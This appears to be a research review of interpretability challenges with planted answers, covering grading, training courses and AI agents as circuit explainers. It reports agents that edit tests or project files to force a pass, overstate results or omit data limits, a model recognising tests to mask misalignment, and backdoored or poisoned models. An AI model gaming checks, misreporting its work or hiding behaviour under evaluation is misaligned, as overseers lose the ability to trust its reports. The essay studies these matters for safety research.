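No single cut-off on the original position separates sentences that mention a country from those that don't. A cut-off of 1.5 on the last column, which is also the distance from zero, does separate them. The two explanations therefore agree closely despite their different wording.

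The prize-winning entry covered more of the structure by finding a second dimension in which position also depends on the sentence's sentiment. It also had strong causal evidence. Moving sentences without a country towards the centre changed the network's answer about countries 82.1% of the time, and moving sentences with a country outwards changed it 99.2% of the time. The other seven answers changed at most 1.2% of the time.

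The main forms of answer reward different things:

| Form of answer | What it rewards | Cost of marking | How solvers can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | A convincing mechanism with good evidence | An expert has to read every entry | Select favourable evidence or present guesses as findings |
| Score on unseen examples | Correct predictions or working weights | Very little once the test exists | Use a forbidden method or adjust entries to the score |
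| One hidden answer | Finding it by any route | Almost nothing | Copy it or bypass most of the network |

ARC combined a score with written explanations in its White-Box Estimation Challenge. It warned that contestants could cheat the software that counts their computation, for instance by changing the counts stored in memory. For the prize that depends on written explanations, ARC expected to read those of the highest-scoring entries first. This saves reading time but could overlook a good idea that was badly implemented. ARC also asked contestants to disclose AI-written text and label guesses, and warned that it might skip entries that confidently make dubious claims.

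AI has made it harder to infer human skill from whether someone solved a puzzle. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Michael Debono (2026) argues that security leaderboards increasingly measure how much contestants can spend on AI. Debono prefers scores that reflect degrees of success, and made a puzzle in which teams reverse-engineered a shooting game and wrote programs to win matches against one another. ARC's score also reflects degrees of success, but such scores alone would not restore the link between results and human skill because, as Debono cautions, AI is very good at improving an entry step by step against a numerical target.

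Someone practising alone has less reason to cheat, so a simpler check might be enough. After explaining the Bau Lab's counting network, for example, a learner could predict its answer to a new sequence with one head ablated and then run the experiment. A wrong prediction would point to a particular part of the explanation as the likely error, and no expert would need to mark the work. The same check would be useless for awarding prizes, because anyone with the weights could run the experiment before predicting.

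## Use in training programmes for AI safety researchers

A learner can predict the effect of an ablation, run it, and see within minutes whether the prediction was right. Ordinary research rarely gives feedback this quickly. Because the challenge has a known answer, the learner can also tell when the work is finished, whereas the study of an ordinary network has no clear end point.

A known answer can also show students how far to trust their own confidence. Suppose a student names ten connections as part of a planted circuit and is 90% sure of each, but only six are right. The Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts, measures the overconfidence:

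$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the student's stated probability for connection $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The student scores 0.33, and would have scored 0.24 by claiming only 60% confidence. After analysing several networks, students can learn how often they are right when they feel sure. Nobody can calculate this score for a circuit in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows $y_i$.

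### The comparison with security training

Capture-the-flag contests introduce people to computer security, give them practice and inform hiring. Acelas, who modelled three interpretability puzzles on them, suggests two reasons for their success. The skills of a security researcher are hard to describe, but it is easier to set a task that requires them. The flag also makes success obvious to the contestant and to an outside observer. Anthropic also compares its auditing game to these contests, and hopes that a mature field could use such games both for practice and to support assurances about a model's safety.

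The comparison with capture-the-flag contests in computer security holds better for teaching than for hiring. Contestants in security break into computer systems, as some security professionals do for a living. People solving an interpretability puzzle look for a structure that somebody planted, and an ordinary network may contain nothing so tidy. A captured flag normally proves that the contestant broke in, whereas a puzzle solver can name a hidden behaviour after one lucky prompt.

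There is little sign that AI safety organisations hire on the basis of such puzzles. The closest example is the Bau Lab's hope that students who want to join could show their abilities by solving its monthly puzzles. ARENA, the training programme behind McDougall's puzzles, selects participants with a coding test and interviews. MATS lists interviews, work tests, coding assessments and writing samples. Any of these could include a planted network, but MATS does not mention one. Security is also a less encouraging example than it was, if Debono is right that its leaderboards increasingly measure spending on AI.

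### Exercises: ARENA's curriculum

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) runs a course of about five weeks in London and publishes its exercises free online. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) lists 12 sets of interpretability exercises. Four use small networks: one that checks brackets, one that does modular addition, one that plays Othello and a toy model of superposition.

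The exercises give students different kinds of answer key. For brackets and modular addition, the course designer knows the rule, and the account of the mechanism comes from researchers who studied the trained networks. In the superposition exercises, the features are known because the exercise generates them. When few features are active at once, five feature directions can form a regular pentagon in a plane, 72 degrees apart. A feature at strength 1 then also produces readings of about 0.31 along the directions of its two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two. Students know which feature was present, so they can recognise the other readings as interference.

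Many of ARENA's exercises also come with automatic tests of the functions that students write. These tests check whether the code works, but not whether a student's explanation of a network is correct. McDougall's *New ARENA material* (2026) describes an exercise that focuses on explanation. Students receive a steering experiment that failed and look for a mechanistic explanation of the failure. McDougall included exercises like this because AI coding agents quickly produce a decent first draft but may later change a test so that their code passes.

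McDougall's *How ARENA course material gets made* describes a process that starts with reproducing a published result. Students are likely to find a hint wherever McDougall got stuck. McDougall aims to end each section with a satisfying plot or model output, not just a passed test. McDougall also prefers topics that researchers are still working on, and decided against exercises on an older technique, causal tracing. One reason was that the obvious network to use was the bracket classifier. Its answer is well established, but it would have made a poor lesson because the published analysis depended more on peculiarities of that network than on general ideas.

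Exercises on small networks with known tasks are a secondary part of the teaching. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* lists the bracket and modular-addition material as optional, after the exercises on building a transformer and on basic techniques. Most of the eight exercise sets that McDougall announced in February 2026 concern language models. Students train probes, query activation oracles, build attribution graphs that trace a model's output back through its features, and write a small version of the Petri auditor. They also work with model organisms that other researchers made.

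The announced sets do not include a blind audit, in which students investigate a model without knowing what is wrong with it. McDougall wanted exercises on training model organisms, perhaps using the open version of the model from Anthropic's auditing game, but did not plan to write them soon. Participants in ARENA's 2026 summer course also asked for material on model organisms.

### Team practice: audits and hackathons

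Anthropic ran its auditing game partly so its researchers could practise audits. Each of the four teams had to decide what to try first, divide the work and submit a report. The people who had trained the model graded the reports. For full credit, a team had to attribute the model's behaviour to errors in reward models and list all 52 errors.

Solving a puzzle alone gives little practice in dividing work or deciding when the evidence is strong enough to report. The game was also useful afterwards, because Anthropic could compare the teams' work with what it knew about the model, and so found that a simple text search worked as well as the winning team's use of an SAE. In a real audit, nobody could have been sure that either method had found the true cause.

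Anthropic considers the game valuable because it gave practical experience and revealed techniques the organisers had not thought of. Anthropic did not test whether the auditors did better on a later model. The auditors also knew something was wrong with the model, so they got no practice in deciding that a model was clean. An organiser could fix this by including some models with no implanted behaviour and counting false alarms.

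Reading about an audit takes far fewer resources than running one. MAIA's *Week 6*, part of a course at MIT, recommends reading Anthropic's account of the auditing game. Participants should learn to distinguish alignment audits from other evaluations and to argue for and against relying on interpretability, and they could meet all these objectives without investigating a model.

Hackathons, in which teams work intensively for a day or more, fall between a solitary exercise and a full audit. Casper's challenges suit this format, since Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed to spend only about 24 working hours on each one. ARENA's summer course included both a hackathon and a week of final projects, and participants valued having two chances to run a self-contained research project. When a challenge has a known answer, the organisers can mark the work before the hackathon ends.

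### Research projects: building the challenge

Fellows in research programmes have built several of the main benchmarks. MATS lists Rohan Gupta and Thomas Kwa as the fellows who worked on InterpBench, and David Chanin as the fellow who worked on SynthSAEBench, which he wrote with Garriga-Alonso. Szablewski and colleagues did their work on training methods at another research programme, LASR Labs. AuditBench came from the Anthropic Fellows Program. Acelas designed the capture-the-flag puzzles during a Swiss Existential Risk Initiative fellowship, with Alexandre Variengien as mentor.

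A benchmark is a convenient project for a new researcher because it has a clear product, it can start small, and other people can use it even if the tools it tests do badly. Such a project may also depend on finding a mentor who cares about the problem. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of both MATS benchmarks and of the project with Evan Anders that planted several circuits in one network, so these three projects are not independent evidence that fellowships favour such work.

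People who build a challenge have to check whether its answer key is true, which solvers can take for granted. Gupta and colleagues had to deal with components that cancelled each other out and so passed the existing checks. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a mistake in their training data made some models write the user's next message. Szablewski and colleagues had to match how often different models showed a quirk before they could compare the models. Researchers need the same skills to check any experiment on a neural network.

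Builders also have to anticipate how solvers might cheat. Acelas wrote rules against gradient descent, long inputs and large batches because each would let a solver score well without understanding the network. A student who has written such rules is better prepared to ask whether a published result relies on a similar shortcut.

However, builders know the answer, so they get no practice in searching for it, and a puzzle may look easier to them than it is. Acelas, for instance, did not know whether anyone could solve two of the three puzzles. Swapping puzzles between two groups of students would give each group practice at both building and solving, and would test the puzzles before anyone else used them.

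### Evidence that the training works

ARENA publishes the most detailed figures. Its eighth course ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, and all 26 people who finished it rated their abilities out of 10 before the first day and again on the last day. The table also shows how many of them chose each week as their favourite, and how long they thought it would have taken them to learn the same material alone.

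| Week of the course | Self-rating before | Self-rating after | Favourite of | Estimated time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 9 people | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8 people | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluating language models | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1 person | 1.3 weeks |

Self-ratings rose most in the evaluations week, even though almost nobody liked it best and participants complained that it gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. A simple explanation is that the material was easier, since participants thought they could have learned it alone in little more than a week. The ratings would be evidence against the importance of fast feedback if they measured learning accurately, but neither self-rated progress nor enjoyment is a test of skill.

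Participants' confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9, but ARENA does not report testing whether they could identify one. It could test this by giving each participant a network with a planted circuit before the course and a different one of similar difficulty afterwards. Some participants said that they and others had got through only about half of the interpretability material, so the test might show that their skill improved less than their confidence.

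The ratings also seem to depend little on what the course contains. In ARENA's fifth course, confidence in interpretability rose from 3.4 to 6.1, almost the same increase as in the eighth, although McDougall had substantially expanded the material in between. People's standards can change as they learn. When ARENA asked participants to look back at their first ratings, most thought them broadly accurate, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves and two said they had overestimated themselves.

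The career figures reflect selection more than teaching. Six of the 26 participants were due to start full-time jobs in AI safety within four months, but all had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about through being at the course or its shared office. Eight participants had already worked or done research in AI safety when they arrived. Average confidence that AI safety was the right field rose from 7.4 to 8.7, compared with 8.3 to 8.7 in ARENA's seventh course and 7.7 to 8.4 in its sixth. Greater confidence may help people choose a career, but it does not show that they are better at research.

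Some of the benefit probably comes from having a timetable and company. One ARENA participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, not learning it faster. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that participants in TARA, a part-time Saturday course that uses ARENA's material, put their chance of finishing the curriculum alone at 41.8% on average. Nine of the 19 who answered put it at 30% or lower. A programme that used other exercises instead of the puzzles might provide just as much structure and motivation.

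MATS reports that its Winter 2024 cohort, which produced InterpBench, had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, and that it accepted 72% of the fellows who applied to extend their research. Acceptance shows that MATS thought well of their work, but it doesn't measure how much the programme had improved that work. MATS also says that alumni have published safety research, joined organisations such as Anthropic and founded a research lab, but the same page doesn't give the share who did each. Even a complete list would not isolate the effect of building a benchmark, because some fellows also worked on other projects. Thomas Kwa, for example, was a fellow on two papers from the cohort besides InterpBench.

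None of these reports has a comparison group, and no published controlled comparison appears to show that ground-truth challenges make people better researchers. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth course, so it could run such a comparison by choosing at random among applicants it considered equally strong, then giving those it admitted and those it rejected the same blind audit several months later. To test the challenges rather than the whole course, it could teach two groups for the same number of hours, one with planted networks and the other with open-ended projects on ordinary models.

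### Do the habits carry over to large models?

Critics of small puzzles can accept that people get better at them but doubt that the skill transfers to the models that matter. Students working on a puzzle are given the question and know it has an answer, so they don't practise choosing a question or deciding whether to abandon it, which is much of research. A student who has explained every attention head in a two-layer network may also expect to explain a large model just as completely, and waste months trying.

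Some prominent mentors have moved away from the goal of complete reverse-engineering. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had turned to practical problems instead. The team was disappointed by progress on reverse-engineering and thought most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. It advises researchers to choose a measurable task on a current model that stands in for a future safety problem, and to try simple methods such as prompting before more complex ones.

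The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. The researchers understood the model only partly and did not need to find its full circuit.

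This shift has also reached students. One participant in ARENA's eighth course asked whether it should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, published at Stanford, urges interpretability researchers to study problems that matter, not only toy problems that illustrate a method.

These criticisms apply more to training that stops at small puzzles than to the use of known answers. Google DeepMind's team recommends finding a model organism's hidden goal as one task, and welcomes newer training techniques because they let researchers study such behaviour with a known ground truth. The team wants measurable tasks because researchers easily fool themselves, which is also the main reason to give beginners an answer key. It also warns that such tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector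 might score perfectly even if it catches only models that openly state an intention to lie.

The team also thinks many of the field's skills carry over to other work, including forming several hypotheses and designing experiments that could disprove them. It considers planning an intervention on a network's activations similar to finding the smallest edit to a prompt that would test an idea. If so, a student who learns on a small network to look for rival explanations should be able to do the same elsewhere. The team is judging from experience and has not compared people trained in different ways.

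Others defend the aim of understanding networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing the mechanism helps distinguish between explanations that are otherwise hard to tell apart. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's announcement, one commenter, thinking mainly of other parts of AI safety, worried that the next generation of safety researchers would give up on deep understanding before they knew what they were giving up. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work, so people who think such work can substantially reduce risk should favour it.

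The commenter's worry is a good reason to keep some small puzzles in training. They are among the few places where a student can see a nearly complete explanation and how much evidence it requires. But they are a poor guide to how often such explanations exist, so a course could also include a network like Casper's, in which a careful investigation did not recover the labelling formula.

### A proposed sequence

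The following sequence is an untested proposal. It starts with networks whose answer keys are almost complete and ends with a model whose makers know only the behaviour they implanted.

| Stage | What students do | How they find out they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled network | Trace a short program and predict the result of several swaps | The network's output differs from the prediction |
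| Semi-synthetic transformer | Name the circuit's connections, with a probability for each | Compare with the key and calculate a Brier score |
| Synthetic activations | Train two SAEs and choose the better one from its reconstruction error and sparsity | Compare both with the true features |
| Small trained network | Write two rival explanations and find an intervention on which they disagree | Run the intervention |
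| Building | Plant a behaviour in a language model, verify it and give the model to another team | The other team finds a shortcut or an unintended behaviour |
| Blind audit | Investigate several models, some of them clean, and report any hidden behaviour with a stated confidence | The organisers reveal what they implanted |

Students build a model organism before the blind audit so that they know how one can go wrong before they investigate someone else's. In the audit, one team should use only conversation with the model while another also uses white-box tools, to show what the tools add. Every team should submit its report before the organisers reveal the answers, because an explanation is much easier to find convincing once its author knows the answer.

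## AI agents as solvers

A language model may have been trained on the paper that explains a circuit. If it then explains the circuit correctly, an examiner can't tell whether it analysed the network or repeated the paper. A planted circuit avoids this problem as long as no published text explains it.

### Reciting a published circuit

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that other researchers had already explained. The agent received 20 prompts for a task and a list of the circuit's components, and had to explain what each component did. It could use the logit lens, see where a head attended, and replace a component's output with its output on another prompt. In each round it read the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds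 per component. Claude then grouped components with similar explanations.

GPT-5 judged the explanations by matching each one to a description in the original paper. The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers, but so did a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered once.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, without letting it run any experiments. Claude listed individual heads by layer and number, with the role of each. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to miss during the main test, because Claude never said that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the paper's vocabulary and still made mistakes.

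Claude could also guess. On a task about which object is in which box, it didn't acknowledge knowing the published findings, but it proposed an algorithm much like the one in the paper. Researchers have studied only a few such tasks in detail, so there are few plausible roles to choose from.

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed each result with a randomly permuted copy of itself:

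$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{original} + \alpha\times\text{permuted}$$

Accuracy hardly changed at lower values of $\alpha$ and fell substantially above 0.7. The fall shows that the agent used the evidence, but it doesn't rule out that the agent also used memory, since scrambled evidence could lead a model to abandon an answer it remembered. The stable accuracy at lower values is also ambiguous, because the evidence there may still have been readable. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a name with a probability of 0.8 keeps at least 0.32 on every prompt. If the noise favours a different token each time, an agent could still see the pattern by comparing prompts.

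### Experts as the answer key

Published explanations can be wrong or incomplete. One paper described an attention head in the language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 other texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time, yet an agent that questioned the published label would have lost marks.

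Comparing final answers also ignores how the solver reached them. The agent wrote new prompts to check whether a head behaved the same way with other verbs or with companies instead of people. The one-shot system could not run such tests but scored about as well.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no experts. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers exchange the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, those that determine what it copies. The average change in the predictions is the distance between the two heads. A silhouette score then assesses the grouping:

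$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is a head's average distance from the rest of its group and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other group. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the score is 0.5. Across five tasks, the experts' groupings had average scores between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18.

On GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, groupings with better scores also agreed more with the experts' groupings (a rank correlation of 0.74). On Pythia's version of the task, the correlation was only 0.03. The score also doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about the heads, so an agent could score well even if it described every group wrongly.

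### AgenticInterpBench

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses planted circuits instead. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, adds written explanations to 84 of the InterpBench networks. The benchmark leaves out indirect object identification because agents might remember the published circuit.

The agent is told which components form the circuit, so the benchmark tests only whether it can explain them. Khan and colleagues traced each of the 163 components back to the step of the RASP program that it carries out, and gave it a short description and one of five role labels:

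| Label | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier results | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects whether a token has some property | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

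The agent has to label and describe each component, then describe the task the whole network performs. It sees five examples of the task but no description of it.

The agent can guess most of the labels without running the network, because it knows which components are heads and which are MLPs. Labelling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would be correct for 104 of the 163 components (64%).

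### Observation, hypothesis and test

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), takes one component at a time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, it analysed the first MLP in the frac_prevs network as follows:

1. **Observation.** It wrote code to record the MLP's output for different tokens. The output for x differed from the others by about 2.65, while the others differed among themselves by only 0.04 to 0.07.
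2. **Hypothesis.** It proposed that the MLP marks whether each token is x.
3. **Causal test.** It replaced the MLP's output for an x with its output for another token, and then did the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, close to the full effect of changing the token itself.
4. **Label.** It chose "indicator", which was correct.

If a test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to three per component. It can run code up to five times in each observation or test.

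A relevant test can still miss a mistake, as the other component in this circuit, an attention head, illustrates. The head gives all the tokens so far equal weight, but in one description the agent claimed that it attends mainly to the x tokens. If each x had twice the weight of any other token, the answer after x, a, c would be 1/2 instead of the correct 1/3. A proposed test was to replace the head's output with its mean and check whether the network's answers changed. They should change whichever description is correct, so this test could not distinguish between the two, whereas inspecting the attention pattern would have shown which was right.

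### What the scores measure

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role labels correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Explanation quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task descriptions correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Qwen's 67% on labels is barely better than labelling by component type. The 83% for task descriptions also needs careful interpretation, because an agent can often work out the task from the five examples. Under HyVE's instructions, the agent should follow the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found.

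Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code with the same Claude model on 31 of the networks, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It described 77% of the tasks correctly, as well as HyVE did. But it ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four cases it never loaded the network. Explanation quality is therefore the best of these measures of whether an agent understood the circuit, and no model scored above 0.59 on it.

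### Where the agents went wrong

The agents' hypotheses were rarely the problem. For a sample of 17 components, Khan and colleagues scored each hypothesis from 0 to 2 on how well it followed from the agent's observations. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all averaged 1.94.

The causal tests were weaker. On the same scale, GPT-5.4's test plans scored highest at 1.71, followed by Gemini's at 1.41 and Claude's at 1.24, but nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed. Common errors included mismatched array dimensions, misused library functions and failing to account for the beginning-of-sequence marker, which shifts every position by one. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, explanation quality fell by 0.07 for Claude and 0.06 for Gemini, but by only 0.01 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's plans evidently contributed little because so few produced usable results.

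The exact ranking of the plans is uncertain, since the sample was small and the two people who rated the plans often disagreed.

### Checking the judges

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the written explanations as wrong, partly correct or correct, and the lower of their two marks counted. Both models were also contestants, so Khan and colleagues compared their marks with those of two people who didn't know which model had written each answer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

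$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two markers agree 90% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.8. For the three-point marks, the researchers used a version that penalises near misses less than larger disagreements.

Agreement (kappa) between the people and the language models was 0.76 for 68 component explanations and 0.80 for 40 task descriptions. The two people agreed with each other more closely, at 0.83 and 0.96. Each language model judge gave its own model a slightly higher task score than the other judge did, but both ranked the four models in the same order.

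This shows that the judges can compare an explanation with a reliable key, but on a natural circuit the key may be doubtful. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They took the reference roles from their own experiments and had people grade the explanations. Claude explained eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini only one, although Gemini had written the best explanations of planted circuits. Gemini often treated signals correlated with the answer as causes of it. One circuit can't establish a new ranking, but it shows that a high score on planted circuits may not carry over to natural ones.

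A failed test led Claude to a better hypothesis about one of these heads. Claude first proposed that the head carried the third number to the end of the prompt, but ablating it did not reduce accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup for two others. Ablating all three reduced accuracy more than ablating only the other two, which supported the new hypothesis.

### Searching for one feature among 131,072

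*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find the feature that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text or reports of clinical symptoms, in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,072 features. The SAE comes from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes its own test sentences, sees which features they activate and submits one feature.

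There are 20 concepts and three equally weighted scores. The selectivity score measures whether the feature is more active on texts about the concept than on other texts. The steering score measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's replies when the feature is switched on. The rank score compares the feature's prominence with that of a reference feature chosen by experts:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{expert}}}{r_{\text{agent}} + r_{\text{expert}}}$$

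Here $r$ is the feature's average position when all features are sorted by activation on texts about the concept. A score of 100 means the agent's choice is as prominent as the experts'.

| | Best agent | Experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.82 (Kimi K3) | 85.56 |
| Rank | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 |
| Selectivity | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 98.92 |
| Steering | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 57.75 |

The agents often designed good comparisons. In one search for the concept of a cat, Claude Opus 5 rejected a promising feature because it was even more active on the words "Copycat killer". But agents also misread their own results. In a search for Portuguese, the same model compared matching sentences in three languages and submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81).

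This benchmark has no planted ground truth. The experts' features are good choices from an SAE trained on a real model, but another feature could be as good. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature with perfect selectivity and a steering score of 88.8, compared with 85.0 for the experts' feature. Its rank score was 3.97 because its average position was about 49 times as far down the list as the experts' feature. This lowered its overall score to 64.2, against the experts' 95.0, though whether it was a worse answer depends on what the feature is for.

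### Rerunning the code behind a claim

Agents can also check interpretability research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, which reads a project's report, reruns its code and tests whether the findings extend to new data or models. They applied it to 30 projects: ten in which an AI agent tried to replicate a published result, ten in which an agent explored an open question, and ten carried out by people.

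The evaluator agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems they had found, and 51 others. Agreement fell to about 45% when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it.

Some of the problems were serious. An agent replicating the indirect-object circuit wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that such agents may repeat conclusions they remember. In another replication, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72.

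There was no planted ground truth here either. One person reviewed each project, so the count of 51 extra problems depends partly on what that person missed and how they interpreted the checklist. For example, the reviewers and the agent disagreed about whether repeated blocks of code were redundant. A designer could create a more reliable answer key by planting known errors in sound projects. Rerunning the code would still not show which of several explanations that fit the results is correct.

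MechEvalAgent's evaluations also need checking. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files.

### What newer models can do

Newer models have overtaken the ones in all these tests, and nobody appears to have published newer scores on AgenticInterpBench. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, by Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute (2026). In that study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays the computer game Breakout. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then each had to turn the network back into a program. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network. Each took about six minutes or less, and both programs chose the same move as the network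 in all 49,189 game positions tested.

Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, so it resembled a compiled network. A challenge of this kind will probably no longer distinguish between strong agents. The networks in AgenticInterpBench have much denser weights, so success on Breakout doesn't show that the same models would explain them.

Astra did less well on networks that Goworek and colleagues had trained on three new games. Given only the weights, it recovered where objects appeared on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. It named Whac-A-Mole in all three runs, but described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when this actually required a separate action. It identified a game about a falling asteroid as "Frogger" every time. The comparison with Breakout is not quite fair, because Astra had no tools for the trained networks.

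It also could not run code when it had to identify the poisoned language model in a pair. It chose correctly in all ten runs when the poison had been present throughout training, and in seven of ten when the poison came at the end. It never found the trigger. In the first case, it relied on the unusual weights of some rare tokens, probably a side effect of the gibberish that the poisoned model had learned to produce. A puzzle may therefore be much easier if solvers only have to identify the altered model than if they have to work out what the alteration does.

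AI has also helped to solve at least one of the human puzzles. The solution to Jane Street's shuffled network in *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* relied on Claude Opus 4.6, and its final version runs in only 3.5 minutes on the GPU of a small desktop computer. There seems to be no published record of an agent solving the Bau Lab's or McDougall's puzzles unaided, but that does not mean that current models can't solve them.

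A public score can become a target for agents. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Claude, with occasional human input, improved an SAE until it matched the 0.97 score of logistic regression probes on the same benchmark. One of its ideas came from a 2010 paper that the human researcher had never heard of. It was still unknown whether the improvements would help on real language models.

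### Keeping a challenge fair

Harder networks alone will not prevent agents from reciting known solutions. The Bau Lab publishes its puzzles' weights and training scripts, and *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* gives a full solution to the counting network, so a future model may have both in its training data. Goworek and colleagues warn of the same problem with the networks in their study.

Designers can publish the training recipe but score agents on private networks trained with it. An agent that repeated the published solution would probably mispredict the effects of ablations in a retrained counting network. Replacing networks this way is easier for small puzzles than for InterpBench.

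Changing the task can also show whether an agent is recalling a solution. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for networks that play Breakout with left and right reversed, or with the board upside down. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored about 515 on that game but almost nothing on the changed versions. The networks Astra wrote for those versions also scored about 515, so it was evidently not copying a network it remembered.

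Another control is to shuffle the weights, so that there is nothing left to find. Astra and Opus 5.5 identified four game-playing networks every time, but did no better than chance once the weights were shuffled. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%. If the test had included only a real Pac-Man network, that answer would have looked like a success.
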